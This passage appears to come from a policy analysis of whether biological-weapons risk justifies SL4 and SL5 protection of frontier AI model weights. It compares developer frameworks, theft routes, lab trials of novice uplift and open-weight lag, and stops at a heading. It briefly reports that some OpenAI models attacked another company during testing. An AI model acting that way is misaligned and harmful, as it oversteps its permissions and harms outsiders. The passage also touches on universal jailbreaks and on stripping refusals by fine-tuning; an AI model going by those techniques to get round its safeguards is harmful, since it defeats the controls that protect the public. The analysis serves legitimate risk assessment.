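A company that adopted SL5 only because its model could help make biological weapons might lose more than one with other reasons for doing so. If most of the model's value came from customers, disconnecting it would destroy much of that value, and the customers would lose its help with harmless work, including medicine.

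### Dependence on government

Thiergart thinks SL5 would need coordination between industry and government, but expects companies to reach SL4 without it. RAND had reached a similar view of SL5, and Anthropic cited that view in 2026 when explaining why it was separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's plans now include "moonshot R&D" projects to look for unconventional ways of achieving unprecedented security.

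A company might need the government's help to vet its staff. Thiergart and colleagues model their background checks on the form that the US government uses for security clearances, but a private company can consult only sources that are lawfully open to it. They doubt that such checks are enough against a major state. In 2025, however, Thiergart called the official US clearance process too slow for the industry, which employs many people who are not US citizens in technical jobs. She also warned that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

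Nevo's proposal goes further. The government would own the full-scale facilities, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. American military and intelligence hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter to test their defences. A government this closely involved could also influence who uses a model and for what. Some people would see that influence as a benefit and others as a serious loss of independence, so it is hard to put a price on it.

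If a government imposed the same security rules on every major developer, no company would lose ground to domestic competitors by following them, though American rules would leave foreign competitors free to spend less. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of improving security, from voluntary cooperation to legally enforced standards, in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They judged that enforced standards had the greatest potential to protect companies against states but would probably impose the highest costs on industry. Their comparison did not include a figure for those costs.

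### Why SL4 and SL5 can give different answers

RAND's experts disagreed about how well security measures can stop attackers, so the benefit of the upper levels is as uncertain as the cost. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, which would leave no reason to pay for SL4 or SL5. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, which would leave little reason to pay for SL5, although SL4 might still stop routine operations. The case for SL5 depends on the view between these two, that the most capable states can defeat weaker defences but much stronger ones would often stop them.

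Whether biological risk justifies each level also depends on how badly a state wants the weights. In this example with invented numbers, a successful theft would cause biological harm worth 40. SL4 costs an extra 5 and SL5 a further 15. The percentages are the chance of theft at each level.

| How the state treats the theft | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Benefit of SL4 (cost 5) | Further benefit of SL5 (cost 15) |
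|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operation | 90% | 20% | 10% | 28 | 4 |
| Top priority | 90% | 85% | 30% | 2 | 22 |

Against a routine operation, the developer should pay for SL4 and stop there. Against a top-priority operation, SL4 alone is a waste of money, but moving from SL3 to SL5 brings a benefit of 24 for a cost of 20. A developer who considered only the first step would turn it down and miss that gain. The developer should therefore assess the whole move from SL3 to SL5 as well as each step, especially if the state would respond to SL4 by trying harder.

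The gain from SL5 also depends on the measures working. If they had only a 50% chance of working, and failure left the weights as easy for the state to steal as at SL4, the benefit would fall from 22 to 11 and SL5 would no longer be worth its cost. This is less of a concern for SL4, because developers know more about how to build it.

A model can move from the first row of the table to the second as it improves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) makes the general point that the threat to data centres grows with the capability of the models inside them. SL4 may therefore be the right level for one model but almost useless for its successor.

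## Who could steal the weights and who would gain biologically

Moving from SL3 to SL4 or SL5 prevents much biological harm only if thefts by states, or by the few other groups with comparable resources, would lead to such harm. The main reason to doubt that they would is that the people who most need a model's help to make a weapon could not steal it.

### The mismatch argument

A model that can guide someone through making a known pathogen is most useful to a person with little training and no experts to ask. Such a person cannot steal weights protected at SL3. The states that can steal them already employ microbiologists, run high-containment laboratories and can train or hire more specialists, so the model would add less to what they can do. If this is right, SL3 keeps the weights from almost everyone who would gain much from them, and moving to SL4 would prevent little additional biological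 harm, however many people a biological attack could kill.

| Possible thief | Could it defeat SL3? | What the model would add to its biological ability |
|---|---|---|
| A few people with science degrees | No | A great deal |
| A well-resourced terrorist organisation | Not if SL3 works as RAND defines it | A great deal, unless it already has specialists |
| A state with capable hackers and a modest weapons programme | Probably | Possibly a great deal |
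| A leading cyber power | Yes | Less, because it has its own experts |

The argument is weakest for states with capable hackers and a modest biological weapons programme, which might both steal the weights and benefit from them. North Korea may be one such state. Its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and the US State Department assesses that the country has an offensive biological weapons programme. Outsiders know little about how good that programme is.

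The argument also wrongly equates a larger relative uplift with greater harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of making a pandemic agent from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and a state team's chance from 20 to 40 per cent. The novice's chance rises a hundredfold and the state's only doubles, but the state gains 20 percentage points and the novice about one. It would take roughly twenty novices to add as much risk as one state team. To conclude that the state matters less, one also has to show that it is much less willing than the novices to use the weapon.

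### Google's "Security Level 2+"

Google uses part of the mismatch argument to set its security recommendation. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has one critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. For such a model, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response.

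Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It recommends only security level 2+ because it believes the actors who would probably gain the most are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders. If that is right, and nobody else would pass the weights on to those actors, biological risk does not justify even SL3.

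In practice, the gap between 2+ and SL3 may be small. Google introduced 2+ in April as an increase in security against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, roughly the group RAND calls OC3. The measures can include tests that imitate advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and often state-backed groups that stay inside a network for months. Google says it follows the goals of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures listed for each.

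Google's reasoning does not include the claim that states have their own scientists. Google has no separate threshold for models that could help a state, or for models that could help design new weapons, so it does not have to compare what a state could do with and without a stolen copy. It recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but not for biology.

These levels are minimum recommendations for the whole field, and Google warns that they will have limited value unless every frontier developer adopts them. Google may protect its own models better, but it also allows itself to accept less than the recommended level, for example if its security already matches what other developers apply to similar models.

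### Anthropic's two answers

Anthropic's conclusion about the novice threshold is close to Google's. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. It expects this to require security precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control of third-party applications and software updates. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards.

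In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Its scenario for novices involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic said it did not require stronger security because it thought a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request, was more likely than theft to give them that access.

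This comparison depends on how easy jailbreaking is, and developers are trying to make it harder. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal that October. Anthropic hoped such work would eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams. If it succeeds, theft will account for a larger share of the remaining risk. A copy of the weights on a public website could also reach as many people as a universal jailbreak.

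Anthropic recommends much stronger security at the novel-weapons threshold. It wants developers to ensure that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which it thinks would probably mean security roughly in line with SL4. The mismatch between who could steal the weights and who would gain from them is smaller here because those who would gain are more capable. The well-funded programme Anthropic has in mind can afford better hackers than a lone graduate can, but it would still benefit from the model because it lacks the specialists the model would replace.

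The recommended level of SL4 could also change. Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system for enforcing the industry-wide recommendations. If a leading cyber power stayed outside such a system and might plausibly steal the weights for biological purposes, the same reasoning could require SL5.

Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 itself. At the novel-weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying ways someone could make such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. The company argues that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to build stronger defences while its rivals carried on.

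Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that could design new biological weapons but did not meet that definition would not trigger either promise, although Anthropic says it might still pause.

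### OpenAI's unspecified security standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI names terrorism by non-state groups as the danger at this level and requires security controls that include layered defences, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and independent audits.

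OpenAI does not match these controls to a RAND level or to a class of attacker. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody can infer a security level from principles like these. The objection is fair, because companies at SL2 and SL4 could both truthfully claim to have layered defences and audits.

AI Lab Watch also considers biological misuse relatively low-stakes for a model that people can use only through the developer's servers. People will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is a reason to worry less about customers and more about theft, since a developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy.

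A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the pathogens that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most serious. It also reaches the threshold if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI thinks the spread of these abilities could cause millions of deaths. It has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

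A halt is a stronger commitment than Anthropic's at the equivalent threshold, but OpenAI can still decide later what counts as adequate. OpenAI has used the Critical level once, for hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, a post from 1 September 2026, it announced that its Astra model had met that threshold and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. A biological halt would presumably work the same way, lasting until OpenAI had written a standard it considered good enough.

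That standard may change soon. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to revise the framework after some of its models attacked another company during testing. The September post still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the two biological thresholds as Tier 2 and Tier 3.

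| Developer | Security for models that help novices or small groups | Security for models that help to create new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "Security Level 2+" | No separate threshold |
| Anthropic, for the industry | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic, for itself | At least ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, covering more uses |
| OpenAI | A list of controls without a RAND level | A halt until it has specified adequate controls |

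None of the three developers cites what novices could do as a reason for SL4 or SL5. Their agreement is only modest evidence for the mismatch argument, because they would have to pay for the extra security. Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 is somewhat stronger evidence against it, since it goes against the company's commercial interest, though a recommendation commits the company to much less than a promise would.

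### From a theft to an outbreak

The mismatch argument considers only cases in which the thief also makes the weapon. A state that steals a model could instead give it to somebody else, lose control of it or publish it. The biological benefit of moving up a security level is therefore a sum over several routes, and each route contributes:

(fall in the chance of theft) × (chance that a theft leads to this route) × (extra biological harm if it does)

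The extra harm excludes whatever people could have done anyway, for instance with an open-weight model. Security changes only the chance of theft. To use invented numbers, if SL4 lowered that chance by 40 percentage points and one stolen model in ten reached the public, SL4 would prevent public access in 4 per cent of cases. Even an unlikely route can matter. If public access would cause fifty times as much harm as use by the thief, it would contribute more to the total than a weapons programme that followed half of all thefts.

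### The state's own weapons programme

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, contains the version of the biological case that explicitly mentions states. A tripwire is an ability that should trigger burdensome precautions once a model has it. Karnofsky proposes six, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these two, which resembles the novice threshold, is the ability to advise a college-educated person as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon.

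The other covers a model that could raise several "moderately resourced" state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023. Karnofsky argues that such a model would help many countries develop weapons in secret, because working with AI may be easier and less risky than recruiting leading scientists for a covert project. If more countries had such weapons, the risk of war and accidental release would rise. He concludes that precautions might have to withstand theft attempts backed by state programmes. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold, which the company has since dropped, covered much the same danger.

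This tripwire avoids much of the mismatch by focusing on states that have some scientists but not the best ones. The Soviet programme supports the point about secrecy. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors, including Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain in 1989. A government that replaced some of its scientists with a model would have fewer people who could reveal its weapons programme.

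A state gains in this way only if its programme lacks expertise. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier to misuse, though not an absolute one. Governments can overcome this barrier much more easily than novices can. A model that supplies only knowledge might therefore help a state more than it helps an individual with no laboratory, which is the reverse of the assumption behind the mismatch argument.

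Karnofsky suggests testing for this ability by having a model help people like the staff of second-tier weapons programmes with safe tasks of similar difficulty. His precedent is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They produced a credible design, so a lack of elite experts may hold back a determined government less than Karnofsky's argument requires. But the physicists only had to produce a design on paper, whereas much of the skill needed to make a pathogen work in a laboratory comes from practice.

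Leading powers already have biological expertise, which is a serious objection to protecting weights against them on biological grounds alone. Karnofsky measures the tripwire against the best human teams of 2023, and a state that already has such a team gains mainly speed and secrecy from a model that only equals it. A stolen model would have to be well beyond those experts to change what the strongest programmes could build. The objection is much weaker for the moderately resourced states Karnofsky has in mind.

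Fear of retaliation would tend to deter even a state with a better weapon from using it. Iraq had loaded anthrax and botulinum toxin into bombs and missile warheads by the Gulf War of 1991, but it did not use them. American threats may have been the reason, although one case cannot prove it. Deterrence is weaker if a government expects to fall anyway or thinks that nobody will trace the attack to it. After somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect.

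A state that uses a contagious weapon also risks infecting its own population. This risk should most deter the use of weapons that could kill the most people, because those could cause a pandemic. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing smallpox and plague as weapons, and it would deter a state less if that state could vaccinate its own people in advance.

Neither retaliation nor blowback prevents accidents or misuse by insiders. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, though he died before any trial. If AI led more states to start programmes, there would be more laboratories where these accidents or crimes could happen. Accidents and insiders may therefore account for much of the danger from this route, and estimates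 of it should include them as well as the chance that a government orders an attack.

Karnofsky calls the paper a sketch and leaves significant objections unanswered. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, he wants precautions to reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications. The tripwire describes a harm large enough to justify applying the standalone test, but Karnofsky has not shown that it passes.

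### Transfer to a proxy

A state could give stolen weights to an armed group it supports. For this to end in a biological attack, the state must trust the group with a powerful tool, and the group must want to cause mass death and have a laboratory and people who can follow the model's instructions. Many groups that depend on a state have their own territory and supporters to protect, so they share some of their sponsor's reasons for restraint.

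Governments often supply proxies with money, rockets and drones, but there is no well-documented case of a government giving a terrorist group a biological weapon. A government that did so would risk retaliation and could not be sure how the group would use the weapon.

A model is easier to hand over than a pathogen because it has many uses outside biology. A sponsor might give a group a model for hacking, propaganda or drone design, and the group would get its biological abilities as well. The sponsor could reduce this risk by running the model on its own computers and letting the group send questions. That way it would keep control of the weights and could see what the group asked. A careful sponsor would have good reason to do this, so outright transfer of the weights seems the least likely route.

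### A second leak from the thief

If a state stole a model and protected its copy less well than the developer had, criminals, another state or one of the first state's own employees might take it. The copy could eventually reach the novices whom SL3 had kept out, in which case the mismatch argument would no longer apply.

The two leaks that RAND cites show how easily weights can leak once several organisations hold them. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. A Mistral model leaked in 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Nobody had to break into the developers' own systems in either case. But Meta and Mistral had chosen to share those models, and an intelligence agency would presumably be more careful with weights it had stolen.

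States have lost control of valuable secrets before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Within months, other attackers had used it in the NotPetya cyberattack. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands and took them home. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

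These examples show that a second leak is possible, but not how often to expect one, because a state that keeps its stolen secrets safe leaves no public record of doing so. Nobody has publicly documented a state losing AI weights that it had stolen. The risk would depend largely on why the state wanted the model. An intelligence agency could keep one copy in a guarded building. A government that wanted to strengthen its economy and armed forces with the model would have to install it in many companies and military units, and each copy would give someone else a chance to steal it.

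### Public release

A state or one of its companies could also publish the stolen weights. This would do the most to help novices, since anyone with enough computing power could run the model. The state would have to prefer the effects of publication to keeping the model to itself, and accept that its enemies and extremists at home could download it too.

Governments have published stolen material to hurt a rival. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole emails from American Democrats and released them through WikiLeaks and other outlets. Those emails were of little further use once the agency had read them, while a frontier model would remain useful for months or years. No government is known to have published stolen frontier weights, and a state could embarrass a developer by proving that it had the weights, without publishing them.

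A disguised release seems more plausible. A company that received the weights from its government could train the model further, rename it and publish it as its own to attract users. If the company did not remove the model's knowledge of biology, the public would have that knowledge without the original safeguards. A smaller model trained to imitate the stolen one would run on cheaper computers, although it might lose some of the abilities that made the original dangerous.

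Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent every derivative model. Through distillation, a company can train its own model on answers from another developer's product without access to the weights. Anthropic noted in 2024 that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. SL4 and SL5 would prevent derivatives made directly from stolen weights, so their benefit is limited to preventing harm from derivatives that a thief could not have produced through distillation.

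### Which routes SL4 and SL5 would block

Stronger security blocks all four routes at the same point, by preventing theft of the weights. The level of security needed depends on who the thief is and how hard they try, so it matters who would probably start each route.

| Route | Likely thief | Effect of SL4 | Further effect of SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weapons programme | A state with capable hackers but few leading weapons scientists | Probably stops most attempts | Small, unless a leading power makes the theft a top priority |
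| Transfer to a proxy | A state that sponsors armed groups | Probably stops most attempts | Small, with the same exception |
| Second leak | A leading power that wants the model for its economy, armed forces or AI research | Limited if the theft is a top priority | Could stop many of the thefts that SL4 would not |
| Public release | A leading power or a company that it supplies | Limited if the theft is a top priority | The same, but distillation remains possible |

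SL4 should mostly stop routine operations by the leading cyber powers, and a moderately resourced state is unlikely to have better hackers than they do. If moderately resourced states are the main biological concern, SL4 would prevent most of the thefts that matter, and biology would add little to the case for SL5. This fits Anthropic's recommendation of roughly SL4 at the novel-weapons threshold.

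The case for SL5 depends more on second leaks and public releases. A leading power with its own weapons scientists would have little reason to devote a top-priority operation to stealing a model for biological purposes. It might steal one to catch up in AI or to strengthen its armed forces, and a copy could then reach people who wanted to cause a pandemic. The standalone test would count that harm in full. A developer that cared only about biology would therefore have to estimate how much states wanted the model for other purposes before deciding whether to pay for SL5.

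## How large and how lasting the biological benefit would be

A stolen model may add little to the biological harm people could do anyway, either because it gives less practical help than its test scores suggest or because the thief could get a similar one elsewhere within months. Researchers have tried to measure both possibilities since 2025, though not yet for the newest models.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

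The most direct evidence comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers, which is roughly what a thief would have.

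Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to carry genes into cells. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory but no protocols, and participants had to choose their own materials from a stock list.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A gap that small could easily arise by chance.

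Other results favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their success, but a tenfold gain is very unlikely.

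The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on its main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also differed from a real attempt in ways that could make AI look more or less useful. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of joining them into one project. But they had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the rules forbade them to study at home. Anthropic's 2025 version of the novice threshold allowed up to a year.

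### Why the models helped so little

How far these results apply to newer models depends on what held the novices back. If they mainly lacked manual skill, better written advice would change little. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that they learned some techniques best by watching someone do them.

The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that wrong advice was frequent, so a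 lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also shows a 2026 model choosing the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model chose the wrong ones. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect today, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not making full use of them.

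High scores of this kind did not predict success in the laboratory. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was one of the models the novices could use that summer.

### The case that hands-on skill is a weak barrier

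Brent and McKelvey reach a more alarming conclusion in their 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how acquired by doing. They questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance accurate. They also use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb to identify elements of technical success that a model can put into words.

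Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, SecureBio's scientists similarly argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*).

A novice needs accurate instructions to succeed, but their accuracy doesn't show how often novices would succeed. Brent and McKelvey's evidence consists of dialogues rather than experiments, and one successful bomb-maker doesn't show how many people tried and failed. But a trial of paid volunteers measures average performance, while the danger comes from a few unusually able and determined people, who could benefit greatly even if the average effect were near zero.

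One of the three models Brent and McKelvey examined was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published for anyone to download. If they are right, dangerous help was freely available in 2024, and no security at Anthropic or OpenAI could have changed that. Their argument raises the estimate of biological risk from AI, but it weakens the case for guarding weights because it lowers the share of that risk that a company could prevent by protecting its own models.

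### Help for trained biologists

A state that used a stolen model in its own weapons programme would give it to trained staff, not novices. Nobody seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial of how much AI helps people with that training, so the available evidence comes from written tasks and expert judgement.

Anthropic ran one such test for the system card (safety report) of Claude Mythos Preview. On written tasks about dangerous biology, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

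OpenAI let outside biologists test GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. They also received a version with its refusals removed, which is probably the closest legal equivalent to a stolen copy. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model outscored every human expert on four tests of knowledge. On one of these, which covers facts that only a handful of specialists know, it scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. SecureBio's staff judged that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work, which is research with both peaceful and harmful applications. The experts still had to supply judgement and perspective that the model lacked.

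The companies' decisions about their thresholds fit this evidence. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. They did so as a precaution, without having found that the models had crossed the novice threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that it has not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. OpenAI treats its leading models as "High" in biology and has not announced that any is "Critical".

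Stealing one of today's best models would therefore probably give a state's weapons programme real help, although the model would not yet replace the programme's scarcest specialists. No one knows how much it would help in a laboratory.

### What a thief could get without stealing

A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best alternative. That alternative could be an open-weight model, a commercial product with weak safeguards, a model the thief's own country has built, or another company's model that is easier to steal. Once any of these is equally useful for biology, protecting the original model's weights no longer prevents much biological harm.

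Google says it may lower its recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection, because "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited". This reasoning is correct for a company that cannot influence the others. But two companies with equally capable models could each cite the other's weak security as a reason not to improve their own, even though a thief would have no easy alternative if both did.

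Open-weight alternatives to the models that first raised concern about novices probably already exist. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model scores 143.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. An open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025 scores 145.8. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, had reached 151.6, higher than GPT-5, the highest-scoring model that Hong's participants used. These scores measure general ability, so they do not prove that the open-weight models are as good at biology, but they make it doubtful that keeping the weights of Claude Opus 4 from a state still does much to reduce biological risk.

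Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how often models refused dangerous biological questions in a test. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half, and users can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Commercial safeguards can have gaps too. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's limited release, refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90 per cent.

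Models trained on genetic sequences are another alternative for people who want to design new organisms. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of these, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose complete genomes, and 16 of their designs became working viruses that kill bacteria, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. Such a model can be relatively small, so a state with good biologists could train one itself. It might supply part of what a weapons programme would want from a stolen frontier language model, though it would not give the same broad advice.

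### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The underlying scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes its central estimate for GPT-5.5.

Several people think the true lag is longer. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) objects that Epoch uses a generous definition of catching up. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. The comparison suggests that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, or nearly eight months rather than four. The post also cautions that the companies hosting open-weight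 models for such tests may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

There appears to be no published estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models in biology. SecureBio gives a figure of around four months in a discussion of safeguards, but that figure covers capabilities in general and may come from Epoch. SecureBio has also compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models on its own biology tests, where GPT-5.5 was at or near the top, but it did not convert the difference into months. Rare specialist knowledge might take longer to appear in open-weight models than general reasoning does, especially if those models are smaller. Four to eight months is a reasonable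 working range for biology, but it is based on evidence from other subjects.

The lag also depends on what developers publish. If the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing their most capable models, or governments prevented them from doing so, a stolen model could remain far ahead of any public one for years.

### A break-even sum

A simple formula shows how much the lag matters to the standalone test:

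required yearly harm = extra yearly cost ÷ (reduction in the yearly chance of theft × years of exclusivity)

"Years of exclusivity" means how long the thief, and anyone who receives a copy, would have biological abilities they could not have obtained elsewhere. "Required yearly harm" is the extra biological harm that one year of this access would have to cause, averaged over all possible outcomes of a theft, to justify the cost of the security.

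Suppose, using invented numbers, that stronger security costs an extra $5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 30 percentage points. If the lag is four months, each theft prevented denies the thief a third of a year of exclusive access. The company therefore pays $5 billion to prevent an expected tenth of a year of access (0.3 × 1/3). To justify that spending, a full year of access would have to cause at least $50 billion of expected harm.

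The last column of the table converts this into the chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, which is again an invented figure.

| Exclusivity | Required harm per year of access | Equivalent increase in the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $50 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| 8 months | $25 billion | 0.25 percentage points |
| 1 year | $16.7 billion | 0.17 percentage points |
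| 2 years | $8.3 billion | 0.08 percentage points |

The increase of half a percentage point is an average over all thefts. If only one stolen model in ten reached people who would use it to cause a pandemic, their access would have to raise the yearly chance by five percentage points to produce that average.

The only survey evidence on this input comes from a forecasting exercise linked to Hong's trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. If the yearly chance of an outbreak costing $10 trillion started at 0.5 per cent, doubling it would add the half a percentage point that the four-month case requires.

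That calculation favors the biological case in two ways. Hong's results make a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models very unlikely, though newer models may help more. The forecasters were also estimating what would happen if models gave novices this much help, but a stolen copy would do that only if it spread widely. If one theft in ten led to public release and the other nine did no biological harm, the average harm would fall from $50 billion to $5 billion a year. Exclusivity would then have to last more than three years for the security to pay for itself.

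The formula also assumes that the thief steals the model on the day it becomes dangerous. If the theft happens halfway through a four-month lag, only two months of exclusivity remain, and the required harm doubles to $100 billion a year.

The result could be different for a model past the novel-weapons threshold. A new pathogen might do far more than $10 trillion in damage, and a loss ten times as large would need only a tenth of the increase in probability to produce the same expected loss. Open-weight developers might also take longer to reproduce such an ability, or decide not to publish it. Biological risk is therefore much more likely to pass the standalone test at this threshold than at the novice one, but the result would depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

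### Buying time for defences

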